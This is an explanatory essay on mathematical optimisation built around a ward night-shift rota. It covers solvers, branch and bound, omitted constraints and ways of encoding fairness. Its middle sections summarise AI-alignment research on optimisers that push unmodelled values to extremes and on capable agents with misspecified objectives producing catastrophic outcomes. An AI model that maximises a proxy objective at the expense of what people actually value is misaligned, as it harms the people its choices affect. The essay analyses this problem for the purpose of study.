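# Human judgement in automated optimisation: the constraints and values that solvers cannot supply

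## What a solver is given and what it returns

Mathematical optimisation is the search for the best choice among all those that a set of rules allows. Hospitals use it to draw up rotas, freight companies to plan routes, and factories to decide what to make on which day. One branch, linear programming, rose to prominence during the Second World War. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum recount in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (2023) that mathematicians and economists in the United States and the Soviet Union were then making large plans on limited budgets, for anything from wood production to the allocation of air forces. At the time, people mostly called the field mathematical programming, where "programming" meant logistical planning rather than computer code.

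A solver is a program that searches for the best values of certain quantities within certain rules. Its input is a formulation, which is a written description of the problem, and it has no other information about the hospital or the freight company. People there have many rules and wishes that they have never written down. Some seem too obvious to mention, and others are still undecided.

### A week of night shifts

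A hospital ward needs one nurse on each of seven nights. Three nurses can do the work. Ana costs 200 euros a night, Ben 220 and Cleo 260, and the ward manager wants a cheap rota.

The modeller, the person who turns a practical problem into a formulation, starts with the decision variables, which are the quantities the solver may set. The rota has 21 of them, one for each nurse on each night. A₁ equals 1 if Ana works the first night and 0 if she does not, B₁ does the same for Ben, and so on up to C₇ for Cleo on the last night. The whole formulation then fits on three lines:

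```
minimise    200(A₁ + … + A₇) + 220(B₁ + … + B₇) + 260(C₁ + … + C₇)
subject to  Aₜ + Bₜ + Cₜ = 1        for each night t = 1, …, 7
            Aₜ, Bₜ, Cₜ are 0 or 1   for each night t = 1, …, 7
```

The top line is the objective, the quantity the solver must minimise (or, in other problems, maximise). The lines below it are the hard constraints, which every acceptable solution must satisfy. Here they require exactly one nurse a night and no fractions of a nurse. A feasible solution satisfies all the hard constraints. There are 3⁷ = 2,187 feasible rotas, including one in which Cleo works the whole week for 1,820 euros. An optimal solution is a feasible one with the best objective value. Here, that is Ana working all seven nights for 1,400 euros. No rota can cost less, because every night costs at least 200 euros.

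That rota correctly solves the problem in those three lines, but the lines include nothing about sleep, so few ward managers would use it.

If the manager adds a hard limit of 1,300 euros for the week, the problem becomes infeasible, meaning that no solution satisfies all its hard constraints. Solvers can help locate the conflict. SCIP, an open-source solver, now includes a tool that looks for an irreducible infeasible subsystem, a set of constraints that cannot all hold together but could if any one of them were removed. For the ward, this set would be the budget and all seven nightly requirements, since six nights would cost only 1,200 euros. The manager must decide which of these eight constraints to relax.

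She might also prefer a soft constraint, a rule that a solution may break, with a stated penalty added to the objective when it does. With a penalty of 30 euros for each night Ana works beyond her fifth, the seven-night rota stays feasible, but the solver now scores it at 1,460.

The rota is a small mixed-integer program, a problem with linear constraints and a linear objective in which some variables must be whole numbers. Hojny, Besançon and colleagues (2025), in *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*, give the general form:

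```
minimise    cᵀx
subject to  Ax ≥ b,   ℓ ≤ x ≤ u,   xᵢ whole for every i in I
```

Here x is the list of decision variables and c is the list of their costs. Each row of the table A, with the matching entry of b, makes one constraint. The lower and upper limits are ℓ and u, and I marks the variables that must be whole numbers. In the rota, x has 21 entries, and each "exactly one nurse" rule counts as two inequalities, at least one and at most one.

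### Branching, bounding and proof

Checking 2,187 rotas one by one is easy, but the number triples with every further night, and industrial problems can have more than a million variables. *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* (Hoen and Gleixner, 2024) describes branch and bound, the method at the core of today's leading solvers. The solver first drops the requirement for whole numbers, which leaves a much easier problem called the relaxation. Dropping a requirement can only add choices, so no whole-number solution can be better than the best relaxed one, whose objective value is therefore a bound. If the relaxed solution is whole, the search is over. Otherwise the solver picks a variable that should be whole but isn't, say one equal to 1.25, and splits the problem into two branches, one where the variable is at most 1 and one where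 it is at least 2. It repeats the process in each branch, and closes a branch when the relaxation there has no solution, when the relaxed solution is whole, or when the bound is no better than the best whole-number solution found so far.

The ward's rota needs no branching because of a theorem of Hoffman and Kruskal, cited by Hojny and colleagues. If the limits and right-hand sides are whole numbers and the coefficients form a "totally unimodular" matrix (every square submatrix has determinant 0, 1 or −1), the relaxation always has a whole-number optimum. The rota meets that condition because each variable appears in only one night's equation, with coefficient 1.

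The pattern breaks if the ward also has five equipment checks to do in the week, and Cleo can do four in a night, Ben one and Ana none. Only the number of nights each nurse works matters here. The relaxation gives Cleo 1.25 nights and Ana 5.75, at a cost of 1,475 euros. The solver then branches on Cleo's nights. If she works at most one, the best plan is one night for Cleo, one for Ben and five for Ana, at 1,480 euros. If she works at least two, every plan costs at least 1,520 euros, so the solver closes that branch. Both branches are now closed, which proves that 1,480 euros is the optimum.

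On large problems the solver often stops before it has searched or ruled out every branch. It keeps the best solution found so far and a bound on the value of the true optimum. The optimality gap is the difference between that solution's value and the bound. Commercial solvers by default accept relative gaps between 0.01 and 0.0001 per cent, according to Hoen and Gleixner. On a bill of 1,400 euros, a gap of 0.01 per cent is 14 cents.

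Solvers also round their numbers, and a rounding error could in principle close a branch that held the best solution. Hoen and Gleixner checked such decisions in a simplified set-up of SCIP, on 57 easy problems and 50 chosen for their numerical difficulty. In the overwhelming majority of cases every decision was right, and errors typically affected fewer than ten of the closed branches. Users who need certainty can now switch SCIP to exact arithmetic and have it write a certificate that an independent program can check. This file contains the problem, the solution and each step of the argument, but it doesn't cover the preliminary simplification of the problem. Exact arithmetic is slower. Hojny and colleagues counted 350 test runs that at least one version of the solver finished within two hours, of which the exact version finished 161 and the ordinary version 342.

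So a proof of optimality, however strong, applies only to the formulation. It shows that no feasible solution beats the one returned, given these constraints, this objective and these data. If Ana's true rate is 230 euros, the proof for 200 remains valid, but the rota is no longer the cheapest. The same limit applies to newer work on AI agents that rewrite formulations to make them easier to solve. Bai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RPX*, built a checker that establishes that the old and new versions have the same optimal value, and it certified a rewritten version of all 240 problems in a standard benchmark collection. A rule missing from the original can also be missing from the certified rewrite, and they write that whether the original formulation matches what somebody asked for in ordinary language "requires separate validation".

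### What may be missing

The missing requirements in the ward's formulation differ in who could supply them.

Some of the missing inputs are facts about the world. Ben may be on leave on Thursday, Ana's rate may go up after her fifth night, and the law or her contract may cap the number of nights in a row. None of this depends on what anybody wants, and better records, such as a leave calendar, the payroll file and the text of the contract, would supply it. A solver can also be given wrong facts. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a delivery company that assumes fixed fuel consumption for its trucks and so ignores speed and traffic lights. More measurement would correct that, if the gain were worth the expense.

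Others are preferences of the person who commissioned the rota. The manager may want Cleo, the most experienced of the three, on Saturdays. She may also be willing to pay something to avoid depending on one nurse all week. Data can hint at these preferences, but it can be ambiguous. If Cleo worked the last ten Saturdays, the manager may have wanted experience on the busiest night, or Ben may have had an evening class, and the old rotas would look the same in both cases. If the manager has never thought about the matter, she has no preference yet and has to form one.

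Other people affected by the rota have claims too. Ana loses a week's sleep, Ben and Cleo lose a week's pay, and the patients on the seventh night get a tired nurse. Research could estimate how often nurses make mistakes after six nights in a row, but it would not settle how much added risk is acceptable to save 20 euros, the amount the ward saves each time Ana works a night in place of Ben. Someone has to decide that, and the manager's own taste is a poor basis for the decision because most of the harm falls on others. Laufer and colleagues make a similar point with a company board that has to divide up its earnings. The board may put dividends first, but may shift money towards pay if it includes union members. Their other example is a shirt-maker that minimises the cost of its cloth and ends up with a factory where conditions are dangerous. They note that nobody can tell from the formulation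 alone whether the modeller overlooked the workers or left them out on purpose.

Facts and decisions are not always easy to separate. A modeller treats a legal limit on consecutive nights as a fact, though it began as somebody's decision about what employers owe their staff. The choice of what to measure can also hide a decision. Laufer and colleagues recount the case of an algorithm that helped distribute health services in the United States by predicting patients' future costs. Black patients had had less access to care, so their costs understated their needs, and the algorithm directed fewer of them to extra help. Data on illness could have improved the scores, but only after someone had decided to rank patients by need rather than cost.

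For the same reason, calling a rota "optimal" does very little on its own to justify it. Laufer and colleagues point out that swapping "minimise" for "maximise" also produces an optimal solution. On the ward, maximising cost would give Cleo all seven nights, for a total of 1,820 euros. Any of the 2,187 rotas could be optimal under a suitable objective.

### Who does what

The manager states the problem in ordinary language, ideally with help from people who know the ward. The modeller formulates it, the solver solves it, and people check the result. *It Was a Magical Box* (Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell, 2025), a study based on interviews with 15 modellers, splits that check into three questions: whether the formulation captures the real problem, whether the code matches the formulation, and whether the method copes with problems of realistic size. Modellers can mostly answer the last two themselves,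 but for the first they need someone who can see when a proposed rota would not work.

That person is usually the planner, who uses, adjusts or approves what the solver returns. If the planner gives two of Ana's nights to Ben before the rota goes out, the week costs 1,440 euros. This change is an override, and it fixes only that rota. Next week the solver will again give Ana all seven nights, because the formulation is the same. Revising means changing the formulation, for instance by limiting Ana's nights, so that every later rota respects the limit. In practice the steps repeat, and the modellers whom Lawless and colleagues interviewed described often going back to earlier stages.

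Researchers often call such arrangements human-AI teaming, but the term is loosely defined. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 experimental papers into five quite different types of team. They object that the current definition, which requires members with "unique and complementary capabilities" who work interdependently towards a common goal, does not distinguish a teammate from a tool. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) accepts an AI system as a team member if it takes on roles and responsibilities and can function interdependently, and adds that this does not imply that the system is like a human or that people lose any control. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the disagreement over the word to the 1960s, when the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider imagined a partnership with the machine and his fellow pioneer Douglas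 Engelbart wanted instruments that people control. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman now argues for "supertool" over "teammate".

The modest sense of the term is enough for a planner and a solver. Their work fits Hughes and Habli's category of sequential interdependence, in which one member must act before another can. The solver cannot start without a formulation, and the planner cannot check the result until the solver has finished. The planner keeps authority over the rota.

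## How an optimiser exploits a missing constraint

Almost anyone who worked on the ward would immediately reject Ana's seven-night rota. Suppose the reason is that no nurse works more than three nights a week, a rule nobody wrote down because everybody knows it. Adding this rule to the formulation takes one line per nurse.

```
A₁ + … + A₇ ≤ 3
B₁ + … + B₇ ≤ 3
C₁ + … + C₇ ≤ 3
```

With these lines in place, the cheapest rota gives Ana three nights, Ben three and Cleo one, at a cost of 600 + 660 + 260 = 1,520 euros. The earlier rota cost 1,400 euros, which is 120 less, only because it broke the rule. Of Ana's four surplus nights, three go to Ben at 20 euros extra each and one goes to Cleo at 60 extra, which makes 120.

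### Why the reported cost can only fall

In any problem, leaving out a rule can add feasible solutions without removing any, so the lowest cost can fall but cannot rise. On the ward, only 1,050 of the 2,187 rotas that are feasible without the three-night rule obey it.

This makes the incomplete formulation a relaxation of the real problem. Branch and bound deliberately creates relaxations and uses their values only as bounds. When a modeller creates one by forgetting a rule, people mistake its bound for an achievable cost. Here, 1,400 euros is only a lower bound, and every acceptable rota for the ward costs more.

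If the solver's rota happens to obey the missing rule, it is also the best rota under that rule, because it is the best of all the rotas allowed without it. If it breaks the rule, the reported cost is usually too low, and a reader can't tell this from the figure alone. A manager who compares two formulations by reported cost will therefore tend to favour the one that omits more rules.

### Why the rota goes to an extreme

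The larger feasible set explains why the cost fell, but Ana got seven nights rather than four because the objective is linear. Moving a night from Ben to Ana saves 20 euros whether it is her first night or her seventh. The saving doesn't shrink as she gets more tired, so only a constraint can stop the swaps, and in the original formulation they stop only when she has all seven nights.

Linear constraints define a region with flat sides and sharp corners, called extreme points. A linear cost changes at a constant rate in any fixed direction. From a point inside the region, one can therefore keep moving in a direction that lowers the cost until reaching a side, then follow that side to an edge, and the edge to a corner. If the region has corners and a lowest cost exists, at least one corner attains it. The simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear programs, moves only from corner to corner.

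In *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment on the website Edge.org, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) considers a system that optimises a function of n variables when the objective depends on only k of them. The system will often set the remaining variables to extreme values, and if people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. Russell compares this to the stories of the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". The remaining variables do not always go to extremes, because the optimiser has to move one there only if doing so improves the objective. Ana's free nights fall to zero because each one she gives up saves at least 20 euros.

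Corner solutions can also change abruptly. If Ben's true rate were 201 euros and a clerk typed 199, all seven nights would move from Ana to Ben. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a more serious case, in which an agent can either pursue a large final reward or stay at a stepping stone on the way to it. If the objective also gives a small reward for the stepping stone, the agent that scores best on average stays there. The range of achievable outcomes is nearly flat, so a small change in the objective moves the optimum to a distant corner with a far worse result.

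After the manager adds the missing rule, the solution still sits at a limit, though a different one. Laufer and colleagues note that solutions tend to "bump up against" constraints, and in the corrected rota Ana and Ben both work exactly three nights. If the manager thought of three nights as the limit for a bad week, she now has two nurses at that limit every week.

### Dantzig's diet

George Dantzig, who invented the simplex method, ran into missing constraints when he tried to plan his own meals. Dantzig (1990) recalls in *The Diet Problem* that the first large test of the method, in 1947, was to find the cheapest adequate diet. The problem had 77 unknowns and nine equations, and nine clerks with desk calculators needed about 120 working days to solve it. The cheapest diet cost $39.69 a year. The economist George Stigler had already found one for $39.93 with a clever rule of thumb.

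In the early 1950s Dantzig was working at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, when his doctor told him to lose weight. He decided to let a computer choose his food. The model had data on more than 500 foods and a limit of 1,500 calories a day. Because he now cared about hunger rather than cost, he maximised the feeling of being full, which he measured as the weight of each food minus the weight of its water. His colleague Ray Fulkerson was sceptical, and told him that people solve such models to get schedules for others to follow.

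The first menu looked odd but possible, apart from 500 gallons of vinegar, which would weigh nearly two tonnes. Dantzig's data source listed vinegar as a weak acid with no water in it, so its whole weight counted towards feeling full. He decided vinegar wasn't a food and took it out.

The next day's menu included 200 bouillon cubes. Dantzig tried four in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, the doctor replied that they didn't need one, since "most people had enough sense not to consume too much". Dantzig set an upper bound of three cubes a day, and he says that upper bounds on variables in linear programming began this way.

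The next menu included two pounds of bran a day. His wife Anne said she would allow him a couple of cupfuls at most, so he put an upper bound on bran. The menu after that was almost the same, but with two pounds of blackstrap molasses instead of the bran, because the two have similar nutrients. Anne, who had found some good ideas in the menus, then put him on a diet of her own, and he lost 22 pounds.

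These failures had different causes. The vinegar came from an error in the data. The bouillon data may have been right, but the formulation lacked a rule that the doctor thought too obvious to write down. The limit on bran was correct but too narrow, since the reason not to eat two pounds of bran presumably applies to two pounds of molasses as well.

The ward manager can make the same mistake. If she sees Ana's seven nights and limits only Ana to three, the solver gives the other four to Ben, for 1,480 euros. To prevent this, she has to set the limit for everyone.

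### A theorem about incomplete objectives

Dantzig's model had hundreds of foods, but its objective had only one quantity. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask in general when it is harmful to optimise an objective that covers only some of what people value. Their model has a person, a robot that can change the world, and L attributes of the world that the person cares about.

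```
value to the person    U(s), which rises with every one of the L attributes
feasible states        C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute
floors                 sᵢ ≥ bᵢ for each attribute i
proxy objective        Ũ, which rises with J of the attributes, where J < L,
                       and does not depend on the others
```

Here s is the list of attribute levels, and U, C and Ũ are continuous. The condition C(s) ≤ 0 acts as a shared budget, because increasing any attribute uses up some of it. The robot changes the state gradually and maximises the proxy within that budget.

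Their example is a video site that cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of its community. Its designers measure and optimise only the first two. Total value rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happens whichever two attributes they optimise.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem states that if the process settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor. Suppose one of them were still above its floor. The robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the process would not have settled. They add that this isn't surprising and needn't be bad, since the floor may be tolerable.

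The main theorem assumes that, for every level of value u, the feasible states worth at least u form a compact set, meaning one that is bounded and includes its edges. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, for any u, however low, and any attribute missing from the proxy, fully optimising the proxy leaves the person with a value of u or less if that attribute's floor is low enough.

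The proof takes all the feasible states worth at least u and picks the one with the highest proxy score. Such a state exists because the set is compact. From there the robot can again lower the missing attribute and raise one in the proxy, if the missing attribute is still above its floor. The new state scores higher than any state worth at least u, so a robot that pushes the proxy to its limit must end up below u. Conversely, if the set is not compact, the robot can push some proxy to its limit while the person's value keeps returning to u or more.

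Diminishing returns, along with some technical assumptions, are enough to give compactness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value that one more unit adds, divided by the budget that the unit uses. If each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, further gains in the proxy eventually no longer outweigh the losses in everything else.

### Which conditions hold on the ward

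A rota doesn't meet all the conditions, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it.

The idea of a shared budget fits only part of the ward example, because the solver drives down an omitted quantity only when raising it would conflict with the objective. Giving Ana a free night costs money, as does giving Ben or Cleo any pay, and all three quantities are zero in the solver's rota. But Cleo is the most expensive nurse, so each of her free nights saves money, and she gets all seven.

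Other constraints can protect something by accident. In the version of the ward with five equipment checks, the cheapest rota gave Ana five nights rather than seven, because the checks required Ben and Cleo for one night each. Nobody added the checks to give Ana more rest, and if the ward bought equipment that didn't need them, she would be back to seven nights.

The proofs use small, continuous trades, whereas a rota changes by whole nights. This makes little difference here, because moving one whole night has the same effect, but in other problems a suitable swap may not exist. The set of 2,187 rotas is compact because it is finite.

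The theorem's arbitrarily bad outcomes depend on a floor that can be as low as necessary, but Ana can't have fewer than zero nights off. The ward's loss can't exceed that of the worst of the 2,187 rotas, which the manager can examine. That loss may still be serious, because a tired nurse can injure a patient. Suppose last month's rota had Ana work three nights and the other two nurses two each, for 1,560 euros. The new rota saves 160 euros, but the manager is worse off if the other changes, including Ana's four extra nights, matter more to her than the saving.

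The remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse carry over only in part. If the robot leaves every attribute outside the proxy unchanged, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. They concede that this is hard to arrange when the list of such attributes is long and mostly unknown. In the other remedy, people replace the proxy at regular intervals with the attributes that matter most then. This guarantees improvement if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react.

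One new line in a formulation can make the answer jump from one corner to another, as it did from bran to molasses in Dantzig's diet. But a ward manager can read a rota before anyone works it, just as Dantzig could reject the vinegar without drinking it. The robot's owner lacks this advantage because, in the model, people see a state of the world only after the robot has produced it.

### Omissions that do no harm

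Many omissions make no difference. Laufer and colleagues call a constraint trivial if adding it leaves the optimal solution unchanged. A rule that Cleo may work at most four nights is trivial on the ward, since the solver gives her none anyway. Whether a constraint is trivial depends on the data. If a pay review cut Cleo's rate to 190 euros, the solver would give her all seven nights, and the missing rule would matter even if the formulation had worked without it for years.

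A solver can also break a rule it was not given, even when keeping the rule would cost nothing. With the three-night limit in place, 140 rotas tie at 1,520 euros, because the cost depends on the number of nights, not their order. In 34 of them, Ana or Ben works three nights in a row. Banning this would leave the cost unchanged, but without the ban the solver may return one of those 34 rotas.

Omitting a constraint also does little harm when the quantity it would limit is tied to something already in the objective. Suppose every nurse earns time and a half from the fourth night on. Ana's fourth night then costs 300 euros, more than Cleo's first at 260, so the solver returns the rota with three, three and one even without the missing rule. But if the premium is only a quarter, Ana's fourth night costs 250 euros and the solver gives it to her, for a total of 1,510. Overtime pay can replace the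 rule only if the premium is high enough, and whoever set the premium probably did so for other reasons.

### Does a better solver make it worse?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell report an argument from AI safety research that better optimisation will amplify the harm from errors in the objective unless people also get better at avoiding or correcting them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a mathematical version for objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. It compares an agent that picks its behaviour without knowing anything about the world or what people want with one that knows the world perfectly and maximises an arbitrary objective. A robot with an untrained control program will probably fall over and lie there, but a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world to suit it.

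An outcome counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between these two levels. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with almost any fixed objective of this kind produces a catastrophic outcome, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Simple or random behaviour stays safe. In the paper's example of software that runs an energy grid, a coding agent acting at random would struggle even to get a change accepted. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives valuable results.

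A ward's solver can only fill in 21 zeros and ones, so it can't cause such a catastrophe. The claim about capability still applies, and the rota is small enough to check it by counting. In the table, a weaker solver is one that picks at random among all rotas up to a certain cost.

| Highest cost allowed | Rotas | Rotas that obey the three-night rule | Ana's average nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2,187 | 1,050 (48%) | 2.3 |
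| 1,540 euros (10% above the optimum) | 653 | 140 (21%) | 3.5 |
| 1,520 euros (8.6% above) | 442 | 140 (32%) | 3.7 |
| 1,470 euros (5% above) | 71 | 0 | 4.7 |
| 1,400 euros (the optimum) | 1 | 0 | 7 |

By this count, the claim is right about how badly the rota breaks the rule, because Ana works more nights the closer the solver gets to the optimum. It is less clearly right about whether the rota breaks the rule at all. The share of acceptable rotas falls, rises and falls again, and it is already zero at 5 per cent above the optimum, so a solver that stops there is no less likely to break the rule than a perfect one. Real solvers also don't pick rotas at random, and those that move between corners of the feasible region may reach extreme rotas early.

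A weak solver is a poor safeguard. A completely random rota breaks the rule more than half the time and costs 1,587 euros on average, while adding the rule gives an acceptable rota for 1,520 euros. Extreme answers are also easier to catch. Anyone would notice 500 gallons of vinegar, but a busy manager might approve a rota with four nights for Ana and three for Ben, which breaks the rule by a single night.

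Seeing near-optimal solutions can also help people. Energy planners use a method called modelling to generate alternatives, which searches for solutions that cost slightly more than the optimum. *Multi-objective near-optimal necessary conditions for multi-sectoral planning* (2023) traces the idea to Brill and colleagues in the 1980s. These solutions may be better on things that nobody modelled, such as risk or public acceptance. Listing several objectives from the start doesn't solve this problem, as *Computing Necessary Conditions for Near-Optimality in Capacity Expansion Planning Problems* (2021) points out, because planners can only list objectives they already know. The extra cost may hardly matter. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness* (2025), on the operation of power grids, notes that many solutions may differ in cost by much less than the uncertainty in the problem itself.

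The number of alternatives can be huge. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025) handles this by mapping the boundary of the whole near-optimal region, then generating many designs from inside it within seconds. This works because the problem is convex, so any blend of two feasible designs is also feasible. Rotas don't have that property, since a blend of Ana's week and Ben's would require half of each person on the ward, which is impossible.

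For a rota, it may be more useful to look for what all the near-optimal solutions have in common, an approach that *Multi-objective near-optimal necessary conditions for multi-sectoral planning* credits to Dubois and Ernst. Ana works at least four nights in every rota within 5 per cent of the ward's optimum. A head nurse who knew only that could tell the manager that none of the 71 rotas would be acceptable.

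## Writing a value as a constraint, a weight or a priority

With the three-night rule in the formulation, Ana and Ben work three nights each and Cleo works one, for a total of 1,520 euros. Suppose Cleo complains that she can't live on one night's pay, and the manager agrees that the ward should share the nights more evenly. A solver can't use "more evenly", so the modeller has to pick a quantity that measures evenness and then decide what the solver should do with it.

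An obvious measure is the gap between the most and fewest nights any nurse works. Leaving the three-night rule aside for now, the gap can be anything from one night to seven. It can't be zero, because seven nights don't divide evenly among three nurses. The table gives the cheapest rota for each gap.

| Gap | Nights for Ana, Ben and Cleo | Cost in euros |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7-0-0 | 1,400 |
| 6 | 6-1-0 | 1,420 |
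| 5 | 5-2-0 | 1,440 |
| 4 | 4-3-0 | 1,460 |
| 3 | 4-2-1 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 3-3-1 | 1,520 |
| 1 | 3-2-2 | 1,560 |

### A limit on the gap

The modeller can make the gap a hard constraint. Let a, b and c be the total nights of Ana, Ben and Cleo, and let M and m be two new decision variables.

```
M ≥ a,   M ≥ b,   M ≥ c      M is at least the largest total
m ≤ a,   m ≤ b,   m ≤ c      m is at most the smallest total
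M − m ≤ 2
```

The cheapest rota under this limit is 3-3-1. Whoever writes the limit is claiming that a gap of three is unacceptable however much it saves, and that a gap of two is no worse than a gap of one. Such claims are reasonable for a legal maximum on working hours but odd for fairness, where most people would say that a smaller gap is somewhat better and a larger one somewhat worse.

A limit also has a cost, which the person who set it may never see. Tightening this limit from two nights to one costs 40 euros at today's rates. If Cleo's rate doubled to 520 euros, the same change would cost 300 euros, and the solver would still enforce it.

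### A penalty for each night of the gap

With a soft constraint, the modeller drops the limit and writes the price into the formula as a penalty of w euros for each night of the gap.

```
minimise   cost + w(M − m)
```

When w is below 20, Ana still works all seven nights. The solver returns 4-3-0 when w is between 20 and 30, 3-3-1 when it is between 30 and 40, and 3-2-2, which costs 1,560 euros, when it is above 40. These thresholds come from the nurses' rates. Moving each of the first three nights from Ana to Ben adds 20 euros and narrows the gap by one. Moving the next night from Ana to Cleo adds 60 euros and narrows the gap by two, which is 30 euros for each night the gap narrows. Moving the last night from Ben to Cleo adds 40 euros and narrows the gap by one.

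Choosing w therefore sets a price on fairness, which was zero in the original formulation. A manager who sets w at 25 will pay up to 25 euros to reduce the gap by one night.

By using the penalty, she accepts that money can always make up for unfairness, at a fixed rate. Widening the gap from six to seven counts as much as widening it from one to two. If she thinks the last nights of a long week are the worst, she needs a penalty that rises more steeply as the gap widens.

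The result also changes in jumps. Raising w from 21 to 29 does nothing, while raising it from 19 to 21 moves three nights from Ana to Ben. Real schedules may have dozens of penalties. Kletzander and Musliu (2023), in *Dynamic Weight Setting for Personnel Scheduling with Many Objectives*, give the usual objective as a weighted sum:

```
minimise   w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₛvₛ
```

Here vᵢ is the amount by which a schedule violates soft constraint i. Such weights are reportedly very difficult to set by hand, partly because the same change in a weight can have different effects depending on the objectives involved.

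In Kletzander and Musliu's system, the user states a desired result instead of setting weights, such as cutting one objective by 10 per cent while letting another rise by at most 5 per cent. The software solves the problem repeatedly, and after each round it multiplies the weight of any missed target by between two and ten. If several rounds in a row bring no improvement, it stops and scores each constraint from 0 to 3 according to how much it contributes to the conflict, so that the user knows what to relax. Kletzander and Musliu tested the system on shifts for bus drivers under an Austrian collective agreement and found that it could move the objectives in the desired direction without anyone adjusting the weights by hand.

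Planners probably find it easier to say "a gap of at most three nights" than "27 euros a night". But the scheme still applies an exchange rate, which nobody has chosen. Suppose the ward used this scheme with an exact solver and a starting weight of 25. The first rota is 4-3-0, which misses the target of three, so the weight doubles to 50 and the next rota is 3-2-2. This rota meets the target but costs 1,560 euros, whereas 4-2-1 would have met it for 1,500.

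Changing w in smaller steps would not find 4-2-1 either, because no value of w selects it. When w is 30, that rota scores 1,590, while 4-3-0 and 3-3-1 both score 1,580. For any lower w, 4-3-0 beats it, and for any higher w, 3-3-1 does. A hard limit of three nights finds it at once. A weighted sum can therefore rule out a sensible compromise, and a manager who only adjusts the weight will never see it.

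### The price of fairness

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, define a standard measure of what a fair solution gives up. It is the relative loss in total benefit compared with the solution that maximises the total:

```
price of fairness = (highest total − total under the fair solution) / highest total
```

For a problem that minimises cost, the equivalent is the extra cost of the fair solution divided by the lowest cost. With the three-night rule, the cheapest rota costs 1,520 euros and the most even one 1,560, so the price of fairness is 40/1,520, or about 2.6 per cent.

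Without the rule, the price of the same rota is 160/1,400, or 11.4 per cent. The price is lower with the rule only because it leaves out the 120 euros that the rule already costs the ward. Anyone who quotes a price of fairness should therefore say which constraints were in place, since a long list of constraints makes fairness look cheap.

The measure also depends on whose total is counted. The ward loses the 40 euros, but the staff as a group gain them, because Cleo earns 260 euros more and Ben earns 220 less.

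### A strict order of priorities

If the manager refuses to trade fairness for money at any rate, the modeller can rank the goals and solve the problem twice.

```
first   minimise the gap, and call the result g
then    minimise cost subject to M − m ≤ g
```

This gives 3-2-2, and would still do so if Cleo charged 2,600 euros a night, bringing the total to 6,240 euros. Under a strict order, the smallest improvement in the higher goal justifies any loss in the lower one, and few people hold a value that firmly once they have seen how large the loss is.

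Reversing the order gives 7-0-0. Only one rota costs 1,400 euros, so fairness, now the second goal, has no effect. A lower priority matters only when the higher ones leave more than one option. With the three-night rule in force, for example, a second goal of avoiding three nights in a row could be used to choose among the 140 rotas that tie at 1,520 euros.

Modellers sometimes imitate a strict order with a very large weight. On the ward, any w above 40 has this effect, but only at the current rates. If Cleo charged 2,600 euros, w would have to exceed 2,380.

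### The best outcome for the worst-off

Another approach is to consider only the worst-off person. If nights are a burden, that is the nurse who works the most nights, and the objective is to minimise that number, M. The lowest possible value is three. All 1,050 rotas that meet the three-night rule reach it, including some that cost 1,640 euros, so the formulation needs a second goal. Minimising cost gives a 3-3-1 split of nights, while minimising the nights worked by the next most burdened nurse gives 3-2-2.

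But Cleo complained of too little work. If nights are income, the worst-off nurse is the one who earns least, and the modeller should maximise the lowest pay. The result is then 3-2-2, with Ben the lowest paid at 440 euros. A modeller who encodes fairness this way must decide what counts as being badly off, and must treat gains for everybody else as worthless if they make the worst-off person any worse off.

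The author also has to choose who or what can count as worst off. *Heterogeneous donor circles for fair liver transplant allocation* (Akshat, Gentry and Raghavan, 2022) designs regions for sharing donated livers in the United States, where the supply of organs relative to the number of patients varies greatly by place. Its model maximises the lowest ratio of supply to demand at any transplant centre. This protects the worst-supplied centre but does not determine which of that centre's patients receive livers.

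### A menu of efficient options

The modeller can also leave the trade-off to the manager. A solution is Pareto-efficient if no other solution is better on one goal without being worse on another. All seven rows of the table are Pareto-efficient for cost and gap. The rota 5-1-1 is not, because it costs 1,480 euros with a gap of four, and 4-3-0 has the same gap for 20 euros less. The manager can choose any of the seven, including 4-2-1, which the solver would not have returned under any weight. A school district can choose among timetables in the same way.

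Someone still has to decide what the menu's columns are. This one has only cost and gap, so it doesn't show her that Ana has worked every weekend since March. It also covers only one week. If she picks 3-2-2 every time, Ana always gets the third night, because her nights cost the least. Over three weeks, Ana would work nine nights and the others six each. Giving everyone seven would cost 80 euros more, but a weekly menu doesn't include that option.

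Menus have been tried on a large scale in American kidney policy. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which designs the national rules, has been working on a single score to rank everyone waiting for a kidney. The score rates each attribute, such as blood type or waiting time, on a common scale and then combines the ratings in a weighted sum (OPTN, 2022). The OPTN's kidney committee chose ten attributes under five goals and ran a survey on which mattered most. According to a committee summary, the committee then worked with researchers at MIT to learn how the attributes affect one another and to fine-tune the weights (OPTN, 2023).

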